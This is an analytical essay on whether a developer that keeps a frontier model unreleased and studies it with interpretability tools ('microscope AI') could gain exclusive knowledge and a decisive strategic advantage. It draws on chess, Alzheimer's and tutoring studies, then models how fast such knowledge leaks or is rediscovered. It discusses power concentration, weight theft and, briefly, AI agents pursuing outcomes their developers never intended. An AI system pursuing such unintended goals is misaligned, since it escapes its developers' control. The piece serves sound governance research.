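# Exclusive knowledge from frontier AI models as a source of power

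## Studying a model instead of deploying it

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its developer normally makes money by selling access to it or building products on it. A developer or government could instead train such a model, never release it, and have its own staff learn from it. Under this study-only strategy, the model neither acts in the world nor serves outside users. The idea comes from AI safety research, where some people hoped to gain much of the benefit of advanced AI without the risks of letting it act. But the strategy also leaves one party with knowledge that nobody else has, and it is unclear how much power that would bring.

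### What there is to learn from a model

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, a very large set of numbers, until the network does some task well, such as predicting the next word of a text. Nobody writes the procedure the network learns. Developers design the training process but, in almost all cases, do not understand the mechanisms it produces, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors. One of its examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces. Researchers worked out only in retrospect that the network used a method built on the Fourier transform, which re-expresses numbers as waves, rather than adding and carrying as a person would.

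A network's parameters, then, hold the regularities its skill depends on, and people may not know them. Sharkey and colleagues argue that if an AI system outperforms human-designed tools in a scientific field, that suggests it represents something about the world that we don't know. Their standard example is protein folding, where networks predict a protein's structure from its sequence, a task humans cannot do at all.

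Interpretability is the work of finding out what a network has learned by examining its internal computations. One approach is to break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test the hypothesis. Individual neurons, though the obvious choice, are the wrong parts to use because a single neuron often responds to several kinds of thing. Another approach starts from a concept that people already have and looks for the component that corresponds to it.

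Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a way to read concepts inside Claude, the company's language model. For every word in Claude's vocabulary, the researchers found the internal pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. They could then list which patterns were active while the model worked. When Claude processed the raw letters of a protein sequence, the list included the protein's biological function, though the text never mentioned it. To check that the model uses these patterns, the researchers gave it a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared partway through. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Because the method returns words, it will presumably miss concepts that nobody has named. How much of a frontier model's knowledge people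 can extract is contested.

### Microscope AI

Anthropic uses its method mainly to monitor the model. The proposal to use interpretability to learn about the world is called microscope AI. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, described it in his 2019 post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work.) Olah led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, and Hubinger warned that the post gave his own interpretation of Olah's views.

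Olah complained that people worried about AI safety seemed to have accepted that somebody would have to build agents, systems that take actions in the world directly. Much of the danger comes from agents, because a system that pursues outcomes may pursue ones its developers never intended. He agreed that agents would probably be more competitive by default, but thought that nobody had to build them. People could instead train a model only to predict a body of data, inspect it with interpretability tools to find out what it had learned, and use the findings to inform whatever they wanted to do. A person would normally take that last step, though the post also allows for "some automated way".

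Olah's favourite example was Google Translate. People use the ordinary product for the translations it returns. The microscope version would be an interface to all the linguistic knowledge that Google Translate implicitly contains. Its users would gain extracted insight about the languages, meaning knowledge that people can understand and apply without running the model.

Sharkey and colleagues list several small cases of people learning something new by studying a model. One team extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a chess-playing program, and taught them to top grandmasters. Another analysed an image network and found previously unknown visual features that predict which proteins an immune cell produces. These networks were specialised, so the cases are weak evidence about what people could learn from a frontier model.

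Olah doubted that a developer that built only microscopes could keep up with one that built agents. He named four ways in which interpretability could help with safety and ranked microscopes last in importance. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) described a stricter version of the proposal in more detail. In this version, the developer must use interpretability tools during training to verify that the model only predicts and does not optimise, that is, search for actions that serve some goal. If the tools find any optimisation, the developer must halt. Hubinger then divided competitiveness into two parts.

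A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. Based on GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, training powerful predictors seemed to meet this standard, but the resources needed to extract what they had learned were unknown. The judgement about training has held up, since Anthropic still describes language models as starting out as pure next-token predictors, which later training turns into assistants. How much extraction would require remains an open question. The later training also complicates the strict proposal, which calls for a pure predictor, because a finished commercial model no longer is one.

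Performance competitiveness is whether the result can do the jobs for which people want advanced AI, and Hubinger called it perhaps the biggest question mark over the idea. Enhanced human understanding will not steer a robot hand or make millions of small decisions, each worth too little to justify hiring a person. It might serve well where a few very good decisions are needed, as in running a company or doing AI research, since keeping a human in the loop then adds little burden. People might also learn from microscopes how to build other systems safely, and those systems could do the rest. The favourable case matters most for the question of power, because a party may need only a few excellent decisions to get ahead of its rivals.

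The 2019 post *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* connects microscopes to power. If interpretability tools are really good and the largest AI coalition has a strong lead over the next largest, the post suggests, the coalition might be able to stick with microscopes for quite some time. That might be long enough to work out how to align agents, getting them to pursue what their developers intend, or to gain "some sort of decisive strategic advantage". The post mentions this only briefly and does not explain how insight would lead to such an advantage or who would oversee the coalition.

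The 2020 overview makes the same point more generally. Hubinger wanted proposals that were both safe and useful, and one way for a proposal to be useful was to give its developer a decisive strategic advantage that could be used to reduce existential risk. Another proposal in the overview, STEM AI, would train a model purely on science, engineering and mathematics. Hubinger thought the economic gains from it could lead to such an advantage, which might pay for heavy investment in aligning other kinds of AI. The overview thus already considered the power a developer might gain, but counted it as a benefit, on the assumption that the leading developer would use it well.

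### Three practices that need separating

A developer that keeps a model unreleased can learn from it in more than one way, and microscope AI is the most demanding.

People can inspect a model's internal computations and keep what they learn, without having to trust any of its outputs. This requires excellent interpretability tools.

Staff can ask an unreleased model questions and read its replies. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* contrasts this kind of AI, an oracle or tool, with a microscope. This counts as a study-only strategy as long as only people act on the answers, and it doesn't require any progress in interpretability. But staff have to judge whether an answer is right, and if they can't understand the reasons behind it, they will depend on the model for the next one.

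An organisation can run the model as an internal workforce, with copies writing code, running experiments and carrying out projects. The model is still not released to the public, but this goes beyond studying it, because the model acts. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, predicts that a national project racing towards superintelligence would by default automate AI development first, and then the development of other technologies that bring a decisive advantage. It also says that AI systems able to replace human workers might give their developer a large economic advantage without any further push in capabilities.

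Arguments about one of these practices often don't apply to the others. A workforce of AI researchers can speed up its owner's progress even if no human understands anything inside the model. A limit on what people can absorb is a serious problem when they study a model to learn from it, but a much smaller one when they deploy it as a workforce.

### Three kinds of knowledge

What a holder learns from a model matters as much as how they learn it. Scientific knowledge, such as the immune-cell features, concerns how the world works. Strategic knowledge concerns how to prevail over other actors. The AlphaZero concepts are a harmless example, since they help a grandmaster beat an opponent who has not seen them, but an undiscovered weakness in a rival state's computer networks would be more dangerous. Capability knowledge concerns how to build better AI. For example, Sharkey and colleagues point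 out that examining a model can show which parts of its computation a developer could skip to make it run faster without changing the output.

The strict form of microscope AI is poorly suited to extracting strategic knowledge. Hubinger doubted that anyone could cleanly separate a world model from an optimiser, because a model that can identify the best action for a given agent in a given situation very likely has to run some optimisation to do so. Strategists would ask about the best action, so a developer that kept to the rules and halted whenever it found optimisation might learn a lot about science but little about strategy.

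A developer that studies a model only for the science will still find it hard to avoid learning how to make models more capable. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* says that interpretability probably speeds up AI capabilities. Olah argued that this harm would come with a benefit. If designing models from an understanding of how they work internally is better than automated trial and error, capabilities will accelerate, but the field will also adopt a way of working that makes alignment easier. Otherwise, there is little acceleration to worry about. This argument concerns safety for everyone and doesn't address what happens when only one developer has the understanding. In that case, only that developer's capabilities would accelerate.

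### What would count as decisive

"Decisive strategic advantage" is a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In *Superintelligence 7*, a chapter summary for a reading group, Katja Grace (2014) gives the definition as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A company that doubles its profits with private knowledge falls far short of this, as does a state that wins a border war.

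The definition concerns an ability, whether or not its holder uses it. It is also relative to circumstances. The EA Forum's topic entry on the term (2020) notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might no longer be sufficient today. The gap between one project and the rest matters, as does who controls the result. Grace observes that an AI program could be more capable, summed over all its copies, than the rest of humanity, and still give nobody a decisive advantage if the copies had different owners. Control of most technologies is usually divided in this way, but a developer that never releases its model deliberately prevents this.

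Readers of Grace's summary argued over whether the United States had such an advantage during its short monopoly on the atomic bomb. One thought the country might have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942. Grace found the American case plausible but added that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that no small group within the project could easily have done the same. The same distinction applies to AI, where a major state or a single firm might hold the private knowledge.

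Writers who expect AI to produce a decisive advantage mostly have other routes in mind than private study. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which sufficiently advanced AI yields novel weapons and superhuman hacking, and through them dominance. For the claim that exclusive knowledge from a model could lead to the same place, the literature offers the brief remarks in Hubinger's two texts and little in the way of a worked-out argument. Put together from its parts, the argument would need five steps:

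1. People can read valuable knowledge out of the model.
2. That knowledge stays exclusive: for long enough, nobody else discovers it, steals it or hears of it.
3. The holder can turn it into power, whether economic, military or political.
4. The resulting lead lasts or grows.
5. Nobody outside can check the holder.

A decisive advantage requires all of the first four steps to hold, which is less likely than it seems. If each had a 70% chance, independently of the others, all four would hold about 24% of the time. These figures are only an illustration, and the steps are not independent, since capability knowledge would help with several of them. The later steps are also disputed. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), for instance, argues that a huge lead is unlikely while competitors can catch up by stealing a model's weights (its trained parameters).

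The fifth step concerns accountability, since even a real advantage is less alarming if others can see it forming and restrain its owner. In Grace's summary, Bostrom expects very large AI projects to be easy to monitor, and small ones designed for secrecy from the outset to be hard to trace. A study-only strategy could resemble both, because training a frontier model takes a large project that outsiders may well notice, but studying it afterwards needs few people and releases no product for others to examine.

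## How much knowledge people can read out of a model

The first step in the argument is that people can learn something from a model that no human knew before, and then use it without the model. The most careful test so far comes from chess. Machines have outplayed the best humans for decades, and centuries of play show fairly well what humans know, so researchers may be able to tell a new idea from an old one.

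### Searching AlphaZero for new ideas

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) that its network still developed many ideas that human players use. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched for ideas that people did not already know. They later published a journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

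They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that a player can learn and then apply to new positions. When AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The team assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction among these numbers, meaning a vector v whose inner product with the activations (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results) is higher when the concept is present. They accept that this assumption may make them miss some concepts.

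The hard part was finding v without knowing in advance what the concept was. AlphaZero picks a move by combining its network with a search through possible continuations, and the search leaves a record of the line it preferred and the lines it rejected. If a plan lies behind the choice, there should be more of it in the preferred line. So the team looked for a v that satisfies

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t up to the end of the line,

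where z⁺(t) stands for the activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻(t) for those at the same step of a rejected one. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Many vectors satisfy conditions like these. The team took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which pushes most entries to zero and strips out whatever the concept doesn't need.

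They applied the method to positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 points apart on the Elo scale of chess strength, disagreed about the best move. An idea that separates two such strong versions was probably learned late in training and is unlikely to be elementary. The search still produced many vectors, most of which represented familiar ideas or quirks of a single position, so the team needed a way to sort them before asking anyone to study them.

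They first tested whether each concept was teachable. For each candidate, they collected prototypes, positions in which v satisfies the same inequalities, and used some of them to train a student. The student was an earlier snapshot of AlphaZero that knew chess but agreed with the final version on the best move less than 20% of the time. They then tested it on prototypes it hadn't seen and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. With the remaining concepts, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

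The test for novelty compared AlphaZero's games with those of human grandmasters. The team ran both sets through the network, extracted the main patterns in the activations from each, and checked which patterns better reconstructed the concept's vector, v. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the better reconstruction however many patterns they used. That removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates passed both tests. The test is a proxy for novelty, since an idea that grandmasters understood but rarely had the chance to play could pass it. The overall gap between the two sets of games was also modest. In one of the two layers the team searched, the activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions and those from the human games 7,857, a difference of about 5%. The team treats the number of dimensions as a rough stand-in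 for the number of concepts.

### Teaching four world champions

The team then recruited four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. Next they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. Finally they solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

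| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score went from 25% to 47%. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

One of the puzzles illustrates what the grandmasters were learning. The grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square after a black pawn advanced to attack it. This seemingly wasteful detour drew the pawn forward and weakened the black king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work that would otherwise lose the game. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles beforehand and two of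 four afterwards.

The study can't rule out other explanations for the champions' improvement. It had no comparison group of grandmasters who received no teaching or who studied random AlphaZero positions, though the team did make the random-positions comparison for the student network. The champions may have improved through practice, because the second set of puzzles happened to be easier, or because the first round primed them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues raise the last two possibilities, and respond to the concern about priming by saying that players at this level look for non-obvious moves anyway. That is plausible, but a control group would have been better evidence.

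The journal version reports a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. However the gains and losses were distributed, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3 across the 13 concepts, which puts the average at most about 2.7 standard errors above zero. That is still suggestive, but it treats the concepts as independent when each player contributed three or four of them. The researchers call the experiment a proof of concept, which seems right. Four of the best players in the world got better at finding AlphaZero's moves in unfamiliar positions, without a computer, after seeing a few examples. It is less certain that the particular concepts caused the improvement, and the team did not report whether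 anyone won more games.

Two further details matter for a study-only strategy. First, the champions learned from AlphaZero's moves, which are outputs. The researchers chose which positions to show by inspecting the network, but the lessons consisted of lines of play, so this was not microscope AI in the strict sense. Second, the champions apparently learned something useful even though neither they nor the researchers could say exactly what the concepts were. The researchers try to describe the concept involving the bishop, but warn that their description may not capture it and admit that it's "perhaps not immediately clear" what its examples have in common.

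### A blood test for Alzheimer's disease

In a more recent case from medicine, by contrast, the finding is easy to state, but we don't yet know whether it is true. In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, a study of Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model that another company, Prima Mente, had trained on human DNA. The training data included fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood, along with their methyl groups, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente had built a classifier on top of Pleiades that could detect Alzheimer's disease from a blood sample, and Goodfire wanted to know how it did so.

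The researchers expected the Alzheimer's classifier to rely on methylation, which earlier work had linked to the disease. They first trained simple probes on Pleiades' final layer and found that they could recover both the methylation and the length of a DNA fragment. The probes couldn't show which information the classifier used, so the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into separate features, and traced which features drove the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. Cancer researchers already use fragment lengths for early detection, but according to Goodfire, nobody had systematically applied them to Alzheimer's.

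The researchers then tested whether the finding worked without the model. They computed seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements, and kept the 11 that were consistently informative in a cohort of 81 people, about half of whom had Alzheimer's. They put these into a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, and tried it on 25 people from a separate cohort. Its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, was 0.78, compared with 0.5 for guessing. A formula based on methylation alone scored 0.55, and one based on the cell types the DNA came from scored 0.54. A formula that combined all three kinds of information scored 0.84. The final classifier did no better than chance on a set of Parkinson's patients, so it may be detecting something specific to Alzheimer's.

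But the test included only 25 people, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and from 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation. These overlap too much to establish which is better. Fragment length might also reflect how the samples were handled rather than the disease. Goodfire acknowledges both problems and says validation in larger cohorts is under way. No outside group appears to have confirmed the finding yet. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reports that Pleiades is part of a clinical study at 15 sites in the UK and quotes success rates of 89% and above, but those figures are for the whole model, so they are weak evidence about fragment length by itself.

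Anything people learn from a network could be an artefact. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. An interpreter examining such a model would correctly report that fingers predict the fish. Inspection can show what a network relies on, but testing whether that reflects the world takes a separate experiment, which in medicine requires new patients.

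If the Alzheimer's result holds up, it will be a clear example of extracted insight, since a laboratory could use the 11 measurements without running Pleiades. The discovery was easy to state because biologists already had a word for fragment length and a way to measure it, though people had overlooked it for this disease. The chess concepts had no existing names, which may be why they were much harder to pass on.

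### When the network is bigger than anyone's understanding

Someone could accept both results and still doubt that a developer gains much from reading its model. People train large networks because the task is too complicated for them to write down a method. If a person could hold in their head everything that makes the network good at the task, they wouldn't need the network. So people will always be able to extract only a small part of it. Pleiades, for example, has 7 billion parameters, and the formula extracted from it has 11 inputs. A developer that only reads its model will therefore get less from it than one that runs it.

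The chess study gives this objection some support. After the lessons, the champions still missed AlphaZero's move in more than half of the puzzles, even though the puzzles illustrated concepts they had just studied. Each champion had time for only three or four concepts, which is why the study covers 13 in total. Schut and colleagues think more time might have produced deeper insight, but any field has few world champions, and their time is limited.

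How far the objection applies depends on why the machine is better. Schut and colleagues name three possible reasons: raw computing power, new ways of reasoning with existing knowledge, and knowledge that humans lack. Computing power doesn't transfer to people, since a player who mastered every concept in AlphaZero still couldn't search as many lines. Similarly, a model's skill presumably doesn't transfer if it rests on millions of small regularities, each nearly useless by itself. People can learn the part of a model's advantage that can be compressed into a principle, a formula or a handful of examples, but nobody knows how large that part is in a frontier model.

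However, a small part might be enough for someone seeking an advantage, because the objection concerns how much people can extract, not how much the best item is worth. Sharkey and colleagues count a person as understanding a network if they can either predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or use what they know about its mechanisms to achieve a practical goal. Nobody is close to meeting the first standard for a frontier model, but the second is much easier to meet and is the one that matters for gaining an advantage. A developer that learned one way to make batteries much cheaper would benefit even if it failed to understand the rest of the model.

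The developer would still have to find that item, and this was unusually easy for the AlphaZero team. They could generate candidates automatically and test each on a student network, using AlphaZero's own move as the correct answer. A candidate principle of biology has no known answer to check against, so someone has to run an experiment, which may take years. A more powerful interpretability method would mostly add to the candidates waiting to be tested. Goodfire describes its contribution as "hypothesis triage", which means helping to decide which experiments to do first. That can be valuable, but it gives researchers less than reading the answers directly from a model would.

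The methods for reading knowledge out of models also need work. In a January 2025 review, Sharkey and colleagues said the field was still far from most of its goals, which include extracting a model's latent knowledge to improve our own picture of the world. In their view, current ways of splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations, and probes detect correlations, so a probe can find information that the network never uses. Goodfire's researchers ran into a version of this problem when their probes recovered both methylation and length, and they needed a second method to tell which one mattered. Methods have improved since the review, but the search would be much larger in a general-purpose frontier model than in AlphaZero or Pleiades, and researchers would have less idea where to look.

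### Getting a machine to do the reading

One reply to the size objection is that AI systems could search a network, form hypotheses about its parts and report only what seems worth a person's attention. This already happens to some extent. A student network tested the chess concepts before any grandmaster saw them, and the sparse autoencoder in the Alzheimer's work is itself a trained network. Sharkey and colleagues list automating interpretability research among the field's open problems.

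After finding a concept in a model, somebody still has to explain it. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people know more than they can tell. An experienced teacher, for example, may handle a confused child well and be unable to say how. AlphaZero's concepts are even harder to explain, and Schut and colleagues chose not to use written explanations because the methods that generate them can also fail.

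In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could put into words what experts struggle to explain. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 320 snippets of conversation between maths tutors and young pupils. Each ended with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and an expert's reply. They asked the model to write down how the experts were thinking, and it produced an eight-step guide. The comparison was a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing expert tutors. Cho, Funk and colleagues then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths, randomly assigned them one of the guides or none, and had each reply to five mistakes. About 90 people remained in each group after exclusions.

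GPT-4o also graded the replies on a scale from 0 to 10. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. The guide based on interviews cut the gap to 0.43 points, and the guide GPT-4o wrote from the conversations closed it. The difference between the two guides, 0.52 points, was statistically significant. Unlike the chess study, this one had proper comparison groups, so it is fairly good evidence that the guide itself caused the improvement.

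The novices' gains were less impressive than the title suggests. About four fifths of the extracted guide's advantage over the interview-based guide was in how caring the replies were, and the difference in usefulness was not significant. Novices using the eight-step guide were told to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort, and around 60% of them opened with something like "Good try". In a related experiment, where GPT-4o wrote the replies, overall scores with generic tutoring tips from college and university websites were not statistically different from those with the extracted guide, though the extracted guide did better on usefulness. GPT-4o's grading is also a concern. On a sample of replies, its scores agreed reasonably well with experienced tutors' ratings overall, with a correlation of 0.71, but only moderately on usefulness, at 0.54.

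This study shows that a language model can use transcripts of skilled behaviour alone to produce instructions that help a beginner. It doesn't show that a model could explain something no human knows, because the knowledge came from human tutors. It would be worth trying the same method on AlphaZero's games, which might produce the description that Schut and colleagues couldn't provide. That description would be harder to grade, because no human expert could say whether it was right, but the researchers could check whether people who read it found AlphaZero's moves more often.

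If the study-only strategy uses an AI interpreter, people have to rely on the outputs of a running model, which microscope AI was meant to avoid. People might reasonably trust an interpreter much weaker than the model it examines, but it may not be able to do the job. When Cho and colleagues repeated part of their work with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from early 2024, its guides did no better than having no guide. If the interpreter is as capable as the model under study, the developer is again trusting a frontier model's answers.

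Testing each claim avoids some of this problem. Once Goodfire had a formula to test on new people, it did not have to trust Pleiades or the autoencoder, and a mathematician can check a proof without trusting whatever wrote it. Testing works badly for advice that nobody can easily try out beforehand, such as how a rival government would respond to an ultimatum. A developer that relied on AI interpreters would therefore keep most of the safety of a study-only strategy for scientific knowledge, but less of it for strategic knowledge.

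### What the holder has to keep to itself

A developer must control a model's weights to be the only party that can read knowledge out of it. Some methods also require more than the final weights. The AlphaZero team used earlier snapshots from training as students and to find ideas that the network learned late, so a thief with only the finished network could not have repeated their procedure exactly. DeepMind has kept AlphaZero's code and games private. Outsiders can still learn from a model by observing its behaviour, as chess players have long done by giving positions to their engines. A developer can prevent this by never releasing the model.

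The tools for reading knowledge out of a model are harder to keep exclusive. Schut and colleagues published their method in a journal, and Goodfire's autoencoder follows a published design. Researchers from a different company extracted the finding from Prima Mente's model, so at least two firms shared the knowledge from the start. Researchers also take their skills with them when they change employers. Tom McGrath, who worked on both AlphaZero studies at DeepMind, had joined Goodfire by early 2025. A developer could invent better tools and keep them secret, but most current knowledge of interpretability is public.

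People who can recognise a discovery may be the scarcest of the three. The fragment-length result stood out only because somebody knew that the Alzheimer's literature had concentrated on methylation. In chess, only world champions could judge that a plan was both sound and unfamiliar. Schut and colleagues chose them because they suspected that only players at the edge of human knowledge could learn from AlphaZero. A developer that wanted discoveries in biology, materials and cryptography would need leading specialists in each field, and each specialist would then know something worth leaking. Whoever received the leak would not need the weights or the tools. The Alzheimer's finding, if it is correct, consists of just 11 measurements and a formula.

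## How long exclusive knowledge stays exclusive

A developer may find something valuable in its unreleased model, such as a cheap blood test or a way to train models at half the cost. The exclusive window is the time before anyone else has that insight. It closes even if the second party to get the insight also keeps quiet and the public hears nothing for decades. Secrecy can therefore last much longer than exclusivity, and the developer may not notice when its advantage has gone.

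### How the window closes

Rivals can find the same knowledge independently. Developers train their networks on much of the same public data, so if one frontier model has learned a regularity, another of similar ability probably has too. Most interpretability tools are also public. A rival may not even need a model. If the fragment-length test for Alzheimer's works, any laboratory with the right blood samples could have found it by chance. A developer can do little to prevent rediscovery except avoid drawing attention to the question.

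A thief who copies the model's weights gets every insight in them at once, including those the owner hasn't found. The thief still needs computers to run the model and people to study it to extract those insights. Because copying leaves the original in place, the owner may go on believing that no one else has the model.

Staff who know a finding can sell it, mention it to a friend or take it to their next job, and one as short as the Alzheimer's formula fits in an email.

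Finally, using an insight can reveal it. If a firm sells a better battery, a competitor can buy one and take it apart. Other uses reveal much less. A developer that trains models more cheaply with a private method shows only the results, although rivals may infer from them that there is something to look for. The holder of strategic knowledge often has to choose between using a secret and keeping it, since an enemy who realises that someone is reading its messages will change the code. The Victorian polymath Charles Babbage broke a well-known cipher, the Vigenère, and got no credit for it. According to Singh's *Unsung Heroes of Cryptography*, the British government seems to have kept the breakthrough secret so that it could read enemy messages during the Crimean War.

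### What withholding a model prevents

Outsiders can question a released model. They can also collect its answers in bulk and train their own model to imitate them, a process called distillation. The imitation acquires some of the original's skill without anyone stealing the weights, and its owner can then search it for insights. It is an open question how far distillation can help a follower catch up. The *Open-weight models* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists an April 2026 newsletter on whether Chinese and open developers can compete with the frontier this way.

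Outsiders can't distill a model they can't query, because distillation requires a large supply of the model's answers. Withholding the model also hides what has become possible. A chess player who sees an engine win with a strange sacrifice knows there is something to explain, but outsiders who have never heard of a model don't know which questions it can answer.

Withholding a model only partly protects its knowledge. If the developer trains a smaller model to imitate the hidden one and sells access to it, customers may be able to recover some of what the hidden model knows. Withholding also doesn't stop others from rediscovering the knowledge or staff from disclosing it. It probably makes theft harder, because a developer without customers could keep one copy of the weights on machines with no outside connection, instead of running copies in many data centres. But microscope AI requires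 interpretability researchers to see the model's internal computations, which gives unusually deep access to people who could steal information.

### A simple model of the window

Let r be the yearly rate at which somebody else rediscovers an insight, and s the yearly rate at which it leaks, whether through staff, theft or use. If both rates are constant and the two processes are independent, the window has a chance of (r + s)dt of closing in any short interval dt, however long it has already lasted. Multiplying together the chances of getting through each interval gives

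P(still alone after t years) = exp(−(r + s)t),

and the mean window is 1/(r + s) years.

Suppose r = 1, so rivals would take a year on average to find the insight. Suppose also that 100 people have read it and each leaks it at a rate of 0.005 a year, or once in 200 years of employment. Then s = 100 × 0.005 = 0.5, and the insight stays exclusive for an average of 1/1.5 years, or 8 months. The chance that it is still exclusive is exp(−0.5), or 61%, after 4 months and 22% after a year. These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured either rate for insights from a frontier model.

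Employing more readers speeds up extraction but also adds people who can leak. Suppose each reader finds one insight a year and shares it with all the others. Then n readers find n insights a year, each of which stays exclusive for 1/(1 + 0.005n) years on average. In the long run, the developer holds about n/(1 + 0.005n) exclusive insights at any one time.

| Readers | Leakage rate s (per year) | Mean window | Chance of still being alone after 4 months | Exclusive insights held at a time |
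|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 11.4 months | 70% | 10 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 8 months | 61% | 67 |
| 400 | 2 | 4 months | 37% | 133 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 2 months | 14% | 167 |

Going from 100 readers to 1,000 produces ten times as many discoveries but only two and a half times as many exclusive ones. However many readers the developer hires, it never has more than 200 exclusive discoveries at once. A holder is therefore better off with a large team if it can use an insight within weeks, and with a small one if it needs years.

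The developer can soften the trade-off by telling only ten people about each finding. With 100 readers in all, each finding then stays exclusive for 11.4 months on average, and the developer holds about 95 exclusive findings instead of 67. But hardly anyone can see how the findings fit together, and much of their value may depend on that.

Rediscovery this fast limits how long secrecy can keep knowledge exclusive. Even if nobody ever leaked anything, the mean window in the example would be 12 months. The length of the window depends heavily on r, so evidence about r is worth looking for.

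### How soon a rival has a similar model

One indication is how far open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models had been four months behind on average since January, based on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not significantly better than that day's best open model. When it required the open model to score higher than the model it was catching up with, the lag grew to six months. Its earlier estimate, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

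*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reported a similar result in June 2026 using a different index. The open model GLM-5.2 matched the score that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored nine points higher. This lag measures how long ago closed models reached the open model's current score. Open models will take the same time to reach today's frontier only if both groups keep improving at the same pace.

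These comparisons cover released and tested models. For example, Epoch's data list Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician as unreleased and give it no score. Epoch acknowledges that leading labs don't always release their most capable models, and that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively for public ones. Both factors would make the true gap larger than four months. On one of Epoch's own tests, on IKEA furniture assembly, open models trailed by about seven months.

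This blind spot matters a great deal for a study-only strategy, because a developer could be a year ahead with a model that no index includes. Followers may also have kept up partly by learning from released models and from the excitement around them, in which case they would take longer to match a hidden one. But a leader's closest rival is probably another closed lab. In Epoch's May data, three companies were close to level, at least in the models they let others test. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 156.2, with overlapping uncertainty ranges.

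This kind of delay changes the simple model, because rivals can't find an insight in a similar AI model until they have trained one. Suppose r is 0 for the first 4 months and 1 after that, with s still at 0.5. The chance of still being the only one with the insight after 4 months rises from 61% to 85%, and the mean window lengthens from 8 months to about 10.5. The effect is moderate because leaks can happen from the first day. Rivals also have to ask their model the right question and recognise the answer, which could take much longer than training it.

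### What software flaws show about rediscovery

Some governments and firms collect zero-day vulnerabilities, which are software flaws unknown to the software's maker. Like the owner of a private insight, they want to know how long it will be before someone else finds the same thing. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a 2017 study by Ablon and Bogart for the research organisation RAND, gave the first substantial public answer. Ablon and Bogart had rare access to a private collection of more than 200 flaws from 2002 to 2016, 40% of which were still unknown to the public, Federal Times reported.

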